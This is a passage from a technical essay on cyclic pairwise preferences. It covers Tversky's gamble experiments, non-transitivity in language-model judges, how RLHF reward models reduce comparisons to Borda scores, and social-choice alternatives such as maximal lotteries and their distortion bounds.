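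3. Fit scores to the data (the next section explains how) and use the fitted model to simulate several hundred data sets of the same size. Count the cycles and compute the cyclic share in each. If the real values fall inside the simulated range, noise is a sufficient explanation.
4. If they fall outside it, choose the triples with the largest loop sums and have new judges compare them. Twenty options contain 1,140 triples, and some will look cyclic by luck, so the data that suggested a cycle cannot also confirm it.
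5. For a cycle that survives, check whether individual judges run in circles or only the group does. If individuals do, ask them to judge one criterion at a time.

### Gambles that people choose in a circle

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), by the psychologist Amos Tversky, is the best-known attempt to find cycles in individuals' preferences. Tversky used five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24, and each of the next paid 25 cents less with a probability 1/24 higher, so the fifth paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. A spinner showed each probability as a shaded area, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbours and take the larger prize, but to notice the large difference between the first gamble and the last and take the safer one. He screened eighteen students,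 selected eight who showed signs of this pattern, and had them choose between each pair of gambles twenty times. Several preferred each gamble to its safer neighbour but preferred the last to the first.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered these data, along with more than twenty other studies, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They object that Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, which a person can violate without ever having a cyclic preference. Someone may be cautious on some days and adventurous on others, with a transitive ranking each day. Pooling the choices from different days can produce a cycle for the same reason that pooling the twelve annotators does.

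Pooled rankings can produce only cycles of limited strength. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the probabilities of these three choices must sum to between 1 and 2. A person who makes each choice 80% of the time has a sum of 2.4, which pooled rankings cannot produce. Using this test, Regenwetter and colleagues found that the data from many of the studies designed to elicit cycles were compatible with transitive preferences.

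The test is easy to pass with a single triple, since two-thirds of all possible combinations of three win probabilities pass. It is harder to pass with five gambles, which contain ten triples. In the annotators' table, the sum is 7/12 + 9/12 + 8/12 = 2, the largest value that rankings allow.

The reanalysis makes people look more rational, but it does not help a designer who wants a single score. If a person's ranking changes from day to day and the pooled choices form a cycle, no fixed score reproduces those choices, even if the ranking was consistent within each day. A separate score for each mood might reproduce them, if the data include the mood.

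### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare responses. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two such judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' responses in pairs, in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. They did this for four sets of three models, some closely matched and some not.

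The results depend heavily on the treatment of near-ties. In the main analysis, a probability between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie.

| Judge | Violations with near-ties counted as ties | Violations with every pair decided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3.98% to 8.45% | 0.25% to 2.86% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.87% to 22.86% | 0.25% to 1.99% |

Once ties are possible, three comparisons can come out in 27 ways. Fourteen of them violate transitivity, but only two are strict cycles, in which all three preferences are clear. One of the other twelve is a tie between A and B, a tie between B and C, and a win for A over C. A judge with a perfectly good score who can't detect small differences would produce this pattern, just as people can't taste one extra grain of sugar but can taste a spoonful. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti,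 2026) adds this limit to a utility model rather than giving up utility. The right-hand column is the relevant one for strict cycles, and every figure in it is below 3%.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's low figures there do not make it a good judge. For more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its verdicts changed with the order in which the answers were presented, and averaging the two orders left most of its probabilities close to ½. Xu and colleagues suspect that the remaining preferences came from other fixed biases, such as a bias toward long answers. Such a bias can keep the figures low, because always preferring the longer answer is transitive.

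The order of the answers also affects GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. On 217 of the 805 instructions, all three of its verdicts on the three most closely matched models stayed the same when the answers swapped positions. Only one of the 68 violations, near-ties included, occurred among those 217. Xu and colleagues conclude that order is a major cause but not the only one, and that the judge's own criteria can be cyclic when answers are similar. For these models, only one instruction supports the second claim. The first may also be overstated, because answers of nearly equal quality make a judge both sensitive to order and prone to cycles. Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% compared with picking an order at random.

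Changing the prompt helped less. A checklist of questions about the answer reduced violations from 68 to 64, but the number with every pair decided stayed at 23. Asking the judge to reason before answering made it less sensitive to order, raising the number of stable instructions from 217 to 301. But violations also rose, from 68 to 153 overall and from 23 to 47 with every pair decided. *ELSPR* (2025) calls the gains from prompting limited and proposes removing non-transitive preferences from the data used to train judges. This is reasonable if the cycles are noise, but if they reflect conflicting standards, it removes the evidence of the conflict and keeps whichever ranking the method selects.

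Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on twenty models contained no cycles, but they were not additive. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also among the models judged, tied with GPT-4o at 0.50, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus with a win rate of 0.68. If a single score per model determined the win rates, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus at 0.68, but its rate was 0.72. Small discrepancies like this are enough to change the rankings on a leaderboard that compares every model with one fixed baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the twenty models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank every time.

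Both of these judges are now several generations old. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, in which the open model Qwen3-14B compared several responses to each of 100 prompts. The model scored each pair five times on a five-point scale, and Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores across repetitions and both orders of presentation. In one condition the model gave a single verdict based on a whole checklist, and in the other it judged each item separately. With enough responses per prompt, cycles were frequent in both conditions, and often no response beat all the others. Judging the items separately reduced both problems but did not eliminate them.

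Cycles become more common with more responses partly because there are more triples that could form one. Three responses contain one triple, while eight contain 56. The more useful of Zhang and colleagues' two measures is the share of prompts on which no response beats all the others, because a cycle among the worst responses does not affect the choice of the best. Judging checklist items separately also looks somewhat better than it is, because they averaged the rates over items, and a prompt with six items has six chances to contain a cycle.

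### Language models' own choices

Researchers can test a model's preferences about the world for cycles, as well as its verdicts on answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers to get a win probability for the pair. In randomly drawn triples, the probability of a cycle fell steeply as models became larger, to below 1% for the largest. They then fitted a utility to each model's choices, and the fit was better for larger models. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

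A cycle rate below 1%, compared with 25% for coin flips, is strong evidence of a stable ranking. But Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models choose more decisively, which can itself lower the cycle rate. By the formula q(1 - q), a model with an unchanging ranking would go from 19% cycles to 1% if it followed that ranking 99% of the time instead of 75%. The decline with model size therefore need not mean that only small models have cyclic values.

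The choice of outcomes also keeps the rate of cycles low. It is easy to choose between a parrot and a change in property law, whereas Xu and colleagues found GPT-4-Turbo's cycles mainly among closely matched models. A harder test would use outcomes with similar fitted utilities.

Pooling a model's answers over both orders of each pair is a sensible way to remove order bias, but it makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent, with a win probability of ½ on every pair. A real agent sees its options in one order at a time, and its choices could depend on that order even if the pooled table is transitive. Forcing a choice also hides cases in which a model would decline to rank two outcomes, so the completeness that a utility function requires is partly built into the question.

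The fitted utility is less restrictive than a Bradley–Terry score. It gives every outcome a mean and a variance, and the probability of choosing x over y depends on the difference in means divided by the combined spread. The outcome with the higher mean is always more likely to be chosen, so the fit implies weak stochastic transitivity, but not the strong form. If A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 99, 0.5 and 0.5, then B beats C 84% of the time but A beats C only 58% of the time. A good fit is evidence that a ranking exists, but not that the differences between means measure how strongly the model prefers one outcome to another.

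The most disputable step is inferring values from a ranking. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts had almost no cycles because fixed biases determined them, and a model could likewise rank 500 outcomes consistently by how often approving words appear with them in its training text. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated choices, and transitive answers do not show whether a model would follow the same ranking when it acts.

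## Fitting a scalar reward to pairwise comparisons

A designer can fit a score to comparison data even if the data contain cycles. The procedure still gives every option a number, and a reader cannot detect the cycles from those numbers alone. This matters because the behaviour of many language models depends on such a fit, which is the middle stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

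### From comparisons to a policy

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes RLHF in three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good demonstrations. Next, they ask people to compare pairs of responses and fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is usually another language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce responses with higher rewards.

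The second stage assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so response a has a win probability of σ(r(a) - r(b)) against response b, where r is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)) is the logistic function. Training minimises the logistic loss,

L(r) = -Σ log σ(r(winner) - r(loser)),

where the sum runs over all comparisons. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the winner is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if the winner is behind by 2.

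In the third stage, developers look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] - β KL(π || π_ref).

Here y is a response drawn from π, and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model from the first stage. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses, and β sets the size of the penalty. It discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model and preserves some variety. If the policy can take any form, the best one makes π(y) proportional to

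π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C equal probability, B has a reward of 0.34, and the others have 0. With β = 1, the best policy chooses B 41% of the time. With β = 0.1 it chooses B 94% of the time, and without a penalty it always chooses B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error in the reward that looks minor can therefore cause a large error in the policy.

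Both surveys treat RLHF as a standard method in 2026, and Raheja and Pochhi credit it with aligning GPT-4, Claude and other leading models. But alternatives have multiplied. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), solves the last formula for r and trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It keeps the scalar, because the policy's probabilities now imply a reward for every response. Of the seven methods that Raheja and Pochhi compare, four assume the Bradley–Terry model. Developers publish little about their methods, so it is hard to tell how many still train a separate reward model. One good reason to do so is Razin's (2026) finding, in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, that implied rewards often generalise worse than those of an explicit reward model, because they depend more on superficial cues in the wording.

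### Bradley–Terry rewards follow the Borda score

To see how the fit handles disagreement, suppose that the data are unlimited and that each response can have any reward. The two responses in each comparison are independent draws from a distribution D, and P(a, b) is the win probability of a against b. A response ties with itself. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) to zero gives

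Σ D(b) σ(r(a) - r(b)) = Σ D(b) P(a, b),

where both sums run over all responses b. The right-hand side is the Borda score of a, its average win probability against responses drawn from D. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(a), and the function is the same for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating tournament players. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated the Borda result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They also covered the case where a response wins every comparison and no finite reward minimises the loss. Adding a small penalty on squared rewards gives the loss exactly one minimum, which still ranks responses in Borda order when all pairs are equally likely to be compared.

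Suppose the twelve annotators compare each pair equally often. B's two win probabilities add up to 5/12 + 9/12 = 14/12, while those of A and C add up to 11/12 each. The fitted rewards are ln(7/5), or about 0.34, for B, and 0 for A and C. These rewards give B a win probability of 7/12 against each of the others, which matches its total of 14/12. A and C each get 5/12 against B and 1/2 against each other, which matches their totals of 11/12.

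| Pair | Annotators' win probability for the first | Fitted win probability |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7/12 | 5/12 |
| B against C | 9/12 | 7/12 |
| C against A | 8/12 | 6/12 |

The fit gives B a 7/12 probability of beating A, although only 5/12 of the annotators preferred B. Asking more annotators would not correct this if they split in the same proportions.

When all pairs are compared equally often, the rewards depend only on each response's total number of wins. If B beat both A and C by seven to five, and A tied with C, there would be no cycle, but the rewards would be the same as in the cyclic case. Cycles therefore can't be detected from the rewards, so a designer has to test for them in the comparisons.

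Ranking B first is defensible, because five annotators put B first, four put it second and only three put it last, a better record than A or C. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support in any one contest, and cite the classic complaint that this rewards bland options over distinctive ones. A designer might choose the rule because it favours broadly acceptable options, but many adopt it without realising that it is a voting rule.

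Some developers replace the verdicts on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward, which changes the rule, perhaps also without their realising it. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted reward then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. In the example, each response wins one contest, so all three get the same reward.

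Neither rule takes account of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot with mostly well-off users, who prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 100. Mentioning it is worth 19.2 points to the average user, but its reward is ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39 compared with leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression on utilities would recover the average. Ratings can therefore have an advantage over comparisons if people use the scale in the same way, though the experiments with lawyers and art experts suggest that consistent ratings are hard to get. (The next section gives bounds on the welfare that comparisons can lose.)

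### The choice of pairs

The Borda score is an average over opponents, so it depends on which opponents are included. The following table shows the fitted rewards when annotators skip one of the three pairs, with A's reward fixed at 0.

| Omitted pair | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.34 | 0 | B |
| B against C | 0 | -0.34 | 0.69 | C |
| C against A | 0 | -0.34 | -1.44 | A |
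| A against B | 0 | 1.79 | 0.69 | B |

Leaving out the comparison between B and C moves B from first place to last. The two remaining pairs cannot form a loop, so the fit reproduces both perfectly, and a designer who checks it against the data will find nothing wrong. But the fit predicts that C beats B with probability 0.74, while the annotators preferred C with probability 0.25.

This can happen even when the annotators compare every pair. B and C tie for first place if the annotators compare them with each other half as often as they compare each of the other pairs, and C wins if they do so less than half as often.

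The problem can grow during training, because the responses that annotators compare often come from the model itself. Suppose the first reward has moved the policy towards B, so that it now produces B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each. If annotators compare responses drawn from this policy, most comparisons are against B, and A does well against B. The Borda scores become 0.55 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.32 for C, so a new reward model gives A the highest reward. Once the policy produces A 80% of the time, the next reward model gives C the highest reward, and after C it is B again. The policy can cycle indefinitely even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

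### Near-copies

Language models tend to express the same answer in several ways, and this affects the reward even if annotators see every pair equally often. Suppose the model also produces paraphrases of A, which annotators judge exactly as they judge A. The table shows each response's average win probability against the other responses.

| Versions of A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.583 | 0.458 |
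| 2 | 0.472 | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.500 | 0.563 |

Adding two copies of A changes the winner from B to C, because C beats each copy and B loses to each. A gains very little. Removing duplicates would solve the problem if the copies were identical, but two paraphrases may differ in every sentence.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, who weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. Pick a point in this space at random and assign it to the nearest response under comparison. The weight w(a) is the probability that the point goes to a. The weighted loss is

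-Σ w(a) w(b) P(a, b) log σ(r(a) - r(b)) + (λ/2) Σ w(a) r(a)²,

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the rewards finite. If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, three versions of A share its third and get a weight of 1/9 each. Their comparisons with B have a total weight of 3 × 1/9 × 1/3 = 1/9, the same as when there was only one version, so B stays first. Procaccia and colleagues prove that if win probabilities change smoothly from one response to the next, adding a sufficiently close copy changes the other rewards by as little as one likes.

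The guarantee depends on how the designer measures distance, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. If A represented more than half of the space, and B and C shared the rest equally, C would win without any copies. The weights stop the number of paraphrases from deciding the result, but the designer must choose how much of the space each answer represents.

### When a reward reverses a unanimous preference

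If every annotator prefers a to b, an unrestricted fit to the complete comparisons gives a the higher reward, because a has the higher Borda score. Anyone who prefers b to a third response also prefers a to it. But a real reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared. It computes the reward from features of the response, so changing one reward changes others too.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that a scalar reward fitted to pairwise comparisons can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. Their theorem covers linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features, and a broad class of convex losses that includes the logistic loss. Their proof uses two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Suppose two-thirds of the annotators value both equally, while the other third want less detail and do not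 care about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 3 | -2 | 0.94 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | -1 | 0.47 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z′, a near-copy of Z | -0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about -0.005 |

The two groups rank X, Y and Z in opposite orders, so every pair splits two to one. The best fit spaces the three rewards evenly. A reward based only on detail does this, since the detail values are 2, 1 and 0. Any weight on warmth would make the spacing uneven. Adding a near-copy of each response, including Z′ for Z, hardly changes the weights because the copies are so close to the originals. Everyone prefers Z′ to Z, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed, but the fitted reward gives warmth almost no weight and so puts Z′ below Z. This comparison has little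 influence on the fit because the two responses are so similar.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) acknowledge that unanimity is unlikely among many raters, but argue that it is more realistic when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, because one response can be better on all of them. They also show that more flexible rewards can fail in the same way, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. However, their counterexamples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, they use d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A large reward model could probably fit a handful of responses to one prompt without reversing any unanimous preference, but it has to use the same parameters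 for every other prompt.

Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule fitted only to the majority's verdicts still violates unanimity for some data. They propose a rule based on the number of majority contests each response wins, with unanimous preferences as a constraint. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also makes unanimous preferences a constraint in a linear program, so every solution respects them.

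Hollender and Kraiczy prefer to keep the usual loss and change the data. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point evenly in all directions. This removes the weakness in the example, where Z′ and Z were much closer together than X and Y. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking. These conditions are also idealised, and it would be difficult to collect real responses that meet them.

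### What better features can fix

A reward model's features usually come from a neural network, which turns each response into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) measure the excess loss, which is how much worse a reward predicts the verdicts than the true win probabilities would. They split it exactly into two parts. The first part arises when the embedding cannot tell some responses apart, so they have to share a reward. The second part arises when the preferences, averaged over responses that look alike to the embedding, do not match the differences between the rewards. They prove a lower limit on the second part that grows with the square of the loop sums in log-odds.

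For the twelve annotators, the best possible rewards have the following losses, averaged over the three pairs.

| Responses the embedding can tell apart | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 0 | 0.067 |
| B from the other two | 0.058 | 0 | 0.058 |
| All three | 0 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

Even with a perfect embedding, a fitted scalar reward still has 86% of the excess loss of a constant reward. This is close to the cyclic share that Hodge decomposition gave for the same data.

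Dong and colleagues conclude that richer embeddings can make a reward model worse by exposing more comparisons that no scalar can reproduce. They tested this on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human preferences between chatbot answers. As the embedding grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

The claim that agreement cost increases is convincing, but the total loss does not have to rise with it. Between the second and third rows of the table, all the embedding loss becomes agreement cost and the total stays the same. A reward model can always be fitted without using an added feature, so adding one never increases the lowest loss the model can reach with unlimited data. If the total rises in an experiment, the cause must be something else, such as imperfect fitting or a larger embedding that loses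 some of the distinctions the smaller one made. The split is still useful for diagnosis. Better features can reduce the embedding loss, but if most of the loss is agreement cost, the designer needs another kind of model or separate rewards for groups that disagree.

Dong and colleagues also study repeated training, in which each round refits the reward and shifts the responses towards those with high rewards. They prove that the process can settle only where the reward is constant on the remaining responses, an outcome they call degenerate. But their process has no KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy. Without one, a policy that has settled on a single excellent response also meets the condition, so we can conclude little about ordinary RLHF from the result.

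### Arguments for a scalar reward

In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert writes that modelling preferences at best compresses "a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function". The compression loses information, but it lets a reward model learn from few comparisons. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, but 99 win probabilities determine all the rewards up to a constant, as long as they connect every response to the rest. A model that computes rewards from features can also score new responses to new prompts. These predictions are only as good as the assumption that preferences add up. That assumption fails badly for the twelve annotators, but it may be nearly true where people mostly agree, such as on whether a summary is accurate.

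A scalar reward also takes little computation to use. Choosing the best of 64 responses takes 64 evaluations of a reward model, whereas comparing every pair takes 2,016 comparisons. A knockout tournament would need only 63, but if the preferences contain a cycle, the winner can depend on how the responses are paired.

Finally, unless there is a tie, a scalar reward has a single best response, which an agent can choose every time and its designer can inspect in advance. The equilibrium of a cyclic comparison is a lottery, which is harder to test and may be hard to justify to someone who receives one of the less popular answers. A single answer makes sense for a medical dose, but less so for a poem, since everyone who asked would get the same one. Raheja and Pochhi warn that without a KL penalty, a policy trained on a scalar reward ignores minority preferences altogether. The penalty restores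 some variety by moving the policy back towards the reference model, but that model's mix of responses need not match what the minority wanted.

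## Choosing an option from a table of pairwise comparisons

A designer can also skip the reward model and choose an option straight from the table of win probabilities. The table preserves any cycle in the preferences, but the designer still needs a rule for choosing from it. Voting theorists have studied such rules since Borda and Condorcet argued over them in the eighteenth century, and many of their results apply directly.

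### Four rules

The least controversial rule is to choose the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option head to head. But there may not be one. The twelve annotators' responses have no Condorcet winner, because each response loses to at least one other.

The Copeland rule picks the option that wins the most contests, and the Borda rule picks the option with the highest average win probability. The maximal lottery treats the margins as payoffs in a game and picks an option at random, using the probabilities that an optimal player would use.

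| Rule | What it uses | Choice for the twelve annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | Whether one option beats all others | None |
| Copeland | Number of contests won | Three-way tie |
| Borda | Average win probability | B |
| Maximal lottery | Margins as payoffs | A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3, C with 1/6 |

If a Condorcet winner exists, Copeland and the maximal lottery both choose it, but Borda may not. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Because a majority ranks blue first, it beats each of the other colours by three to two. But Borda chooses red, which wins 7 individual comparisons in total, compared with 6 for blue and 2 for green. If green were not on the list, Borda would choose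 blue, although nobody's preference between red and blue depends on green.

Green carries some information here, although Maura-Rivero and colleagues call it an irrelevant alternative and count the reversal against RLHF, which follows the Borda rule. Red's supporters rank blue last, below green, while blue's supporters rank red second. If first, second and third place are worth 2, 1 and 0 to everyone, red is worth 7 in total and blue 6, so Borda makes the better choice. If people care only about getting their favourite, blue is worth 3 and red 2, and the rankings do not show which assumption is true.

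### The margin game

The margin game is Christiano's two-player game with the margins as payoffs, and neither player sees the other's choice. A maximal lottery p is a minimax strategy in this game, so it makes the worst expected margin as large as possible. Finding the worst case only requires checking the opponent's single options, because the expected margin against a mixture is a weighted average of the margins against the options in it.

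Such a lottery always exists, even when the comparisons contain cycles. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite zero-sum game has a value v, an average payoff that the first player can guarantee and the second player can prevent the first from exceeding. Both players in the margin game have the same options and payoffs, so v = -v and v is 0. Some lottery therefore has an expected margin of at least 0 against every option, so it wins against each with probability at least one half.

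A linear program finds it. With M(a, b) as the margin of a over b, choose v and the probabilities p(a) to

maximise v,

subject to Σ p(a) M(a, b) ≥ v for every option b,

with p(a) ≥ 0 and Σ p(a) = 1,

where the sums run over all options a. Since the best v is 0, the annotators' table gives three conditions:

- Against A: -(1/6) p(B) + (1/3) p(C) ≥ 0, so p(B) is at most 2 p(C).
- Against B: (1/6) p(A) - (1/2) p(C) ≥ 0, so p(A) is at least 3 p(C).
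- Against C: -(1/3) p(A) + (1/2) p(B) ≥ 0, so p(B) is at least (2/3) p(A).

The second and third conditions require p(B) to be at least 2 p(C), and the first requires it to be at most 2 p(C), so the two are equal. The probabilities must therefore be in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, which means A has probability 1/2, B has 1/3 and C has 1/6. The following table shows the win probability of each choice.

| Choice | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst case |
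|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 6/12 | 7/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Always B | 5/12 | 6/12 | 9/12 | 5/12 |
| Always C | 8/12 | 3/12 | 6/12 | 3/12 |
| Maximal lottery | 6/12 | 6/12 | 6/12 | 6/12 |

In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. A gets the largest share, even though its lead over B is the narrowest of the three margins. A can lose only to C, and an opponent has little reason to name C because B beats it so heavily.

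### Axioms that single out the maximal lottery

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) derives the maximal lottery from two requirements. Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters would both choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. Composition-consistency requires that adding variants of an option, such as paraphrases of a response, leaves the probabilities of the other options unchanged. The variants must also divide the original option's probability as they would if they were the only options.

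In the annotators' example, adding a paraphrase of A leaves B at 1/3 and C at 1/6. If most annotators prefer the paraphrase to the original, it receives all of A's 1/2. Under the Borda rule, however, adding two copies of A moved first place from B to C.

Maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency because the margins of a combined group are weighted averages of the two groups' margins, so a lottery that no option beats in either group is also unbeaten in the combined group. The harder part of the proof is showing that no other rule satisfies both requirements, given some mild conditions such as continuity and choosing the preferred option when there is one voter and two options. Brandl and colleagues also prove that no rule without randomisation satisfies both.

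*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compares nine rules on these properties, but uses a weaker requirement about variants, called clone consistency. The table below shows five of the rules.

| Rule | Chooses a Condorcet winner | Unaffected by clones | Population-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
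| Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ranked pairs and the Schulze method are more elaborate rules that pick a single winner even when majorities form a cycle. They are reasonable choices for a designer who cannot randomise and expects many of the options to be near-copies of each other.

The theorem of Brandl and colleagues supports Christiano's view that only the minimax equilibrium could be sensible, provided one accepts the axioms. It does not settle his doubt about whether the equilibrium is sensible, because both axioms concern how the choice should change from one table to a related one, not how satisfied people are with the option they get.

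### How much welfare a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure that satisfaction. They assume that each user gives every option a utility u between 0 and 1 and prefers a to b with probability σ(β(u(a) - u(b))). Each user therefore has their own Bradley–Terry model, and β measures how reliably people act on differences in utility. At β = 5, a user chooses a over b 73% of the time if its utility is 0.2 higher, and 99% of the time if it is 1 higher. The data are unlimited but contain only choices. A rule's distortion is the highest average utility of any option divided by the average utility of the rule's choice, in the population that makes this ratio largest.

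The bound for maximal lotteries has a short proof. The logistic curve lies below a straight line in the two utilities:

σ(β(u(a) - u(b))) - ½ ≤ (β/4) u(a) - (σ(β) - ½) u(b).

Average this over all users, with a drawn from the maximal lottery and b as the option with the highest average utility. The left-hand side cannot be negative, because the lottery wins at least half the time against every option. Rearranging the right-hand side gives a distortion of at most

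(β/4) / (σ(β) - ½) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(-β)) / (1 - e^(-β)).

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and about β/2 for large β. So at β = 5 the lottery's average utility is always at least 39% of the best average utility.

No rule can guarantee more if each user supplies only one comparison. Suppose β = 5 and about 2.5% of users value one option at 1 and the other options at 0, while the remaining users value that option at 0 and the others at 0.01. The first group almost always chooses its favorite, and the second chooses almost at random, so every win probability is one half. The first group's favorite has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other option, but it can't be identified from the table.

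Borda's worst case is worse than the maximal lottery's. Gölz and colleagues show that Borda's distortion is at least about β for large β, twice the lottery's, and at most the square of the lottery's bound. That square is 6.4 at β = 5. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) improves the upper bound, showing that the distortion of both Borda and Copeland grows only in proportion to β, however many options there are. It also proves that a rule without randomisation cannot guarantee a distortion below about 5β/8 if it uses only which option wins each comparison, or margins rounded to a fixed precision. For large β, the maximal lottery therefore has a better guarantee, about β/2, than any such rule.

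Bounds like these describe populations constructed to make the rule perform badly. Borda looks much better in studies of average cases. *Optimal Voting* (2026) reviews several of these studies, including a proof by Apesteguia and colleagues that Borda has the highest expected total utility among rules that award points by rank, and work by Pivato showing that Borda is very likely to choose the option with the highest total utility. These results depend on assumptions about how utilities are distributed, but they are probably a better guide than the worst case if a designer has no reason to expect a small group with very strong preferences.

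The difference between the rules grows when a KL limit keeps the policy close to a reference model. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β, while the distortion of a maximal lottery restricted to the permitted policies stays within its original bound. An example with three answers at β = 5 illustrates why.

| Answer | Utility to 97% of users | Utility to 3% of users | Average utility | Win probability against the popular answer |
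|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| Mediocre | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 0.032 |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.036 |

Suppose 99% of the responses offered for comparison are the popular answer, but the reference model almost never produces it. Under the KL limit, the policy must then choose between the mediocre answer and the niche one. The fitted reward ranks these two by how they do against the popular answer, so it ranks the niche answer higher, even though users prefer the mediocre answer 71% of the time when the two are compared directly. The policy ends up with less than a sixth of the average utility it could have achieved. A maximal lottery within the limit avoids this mistake because it compares the two answers directly. The example depends on a large mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues do not determine how badly RLHF can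 do without one.

### Objections to the lottery

Many people dislike the idea of agents choosing at random. Brandl and colleagues reply that a maximal lottery randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner, and then usually among few options. In simulations with up to 30 options, the lottery gave positive probability to fewer than four on average. They also note that the probabilities can be read as shares, for instance of a budget or broadcasting time.

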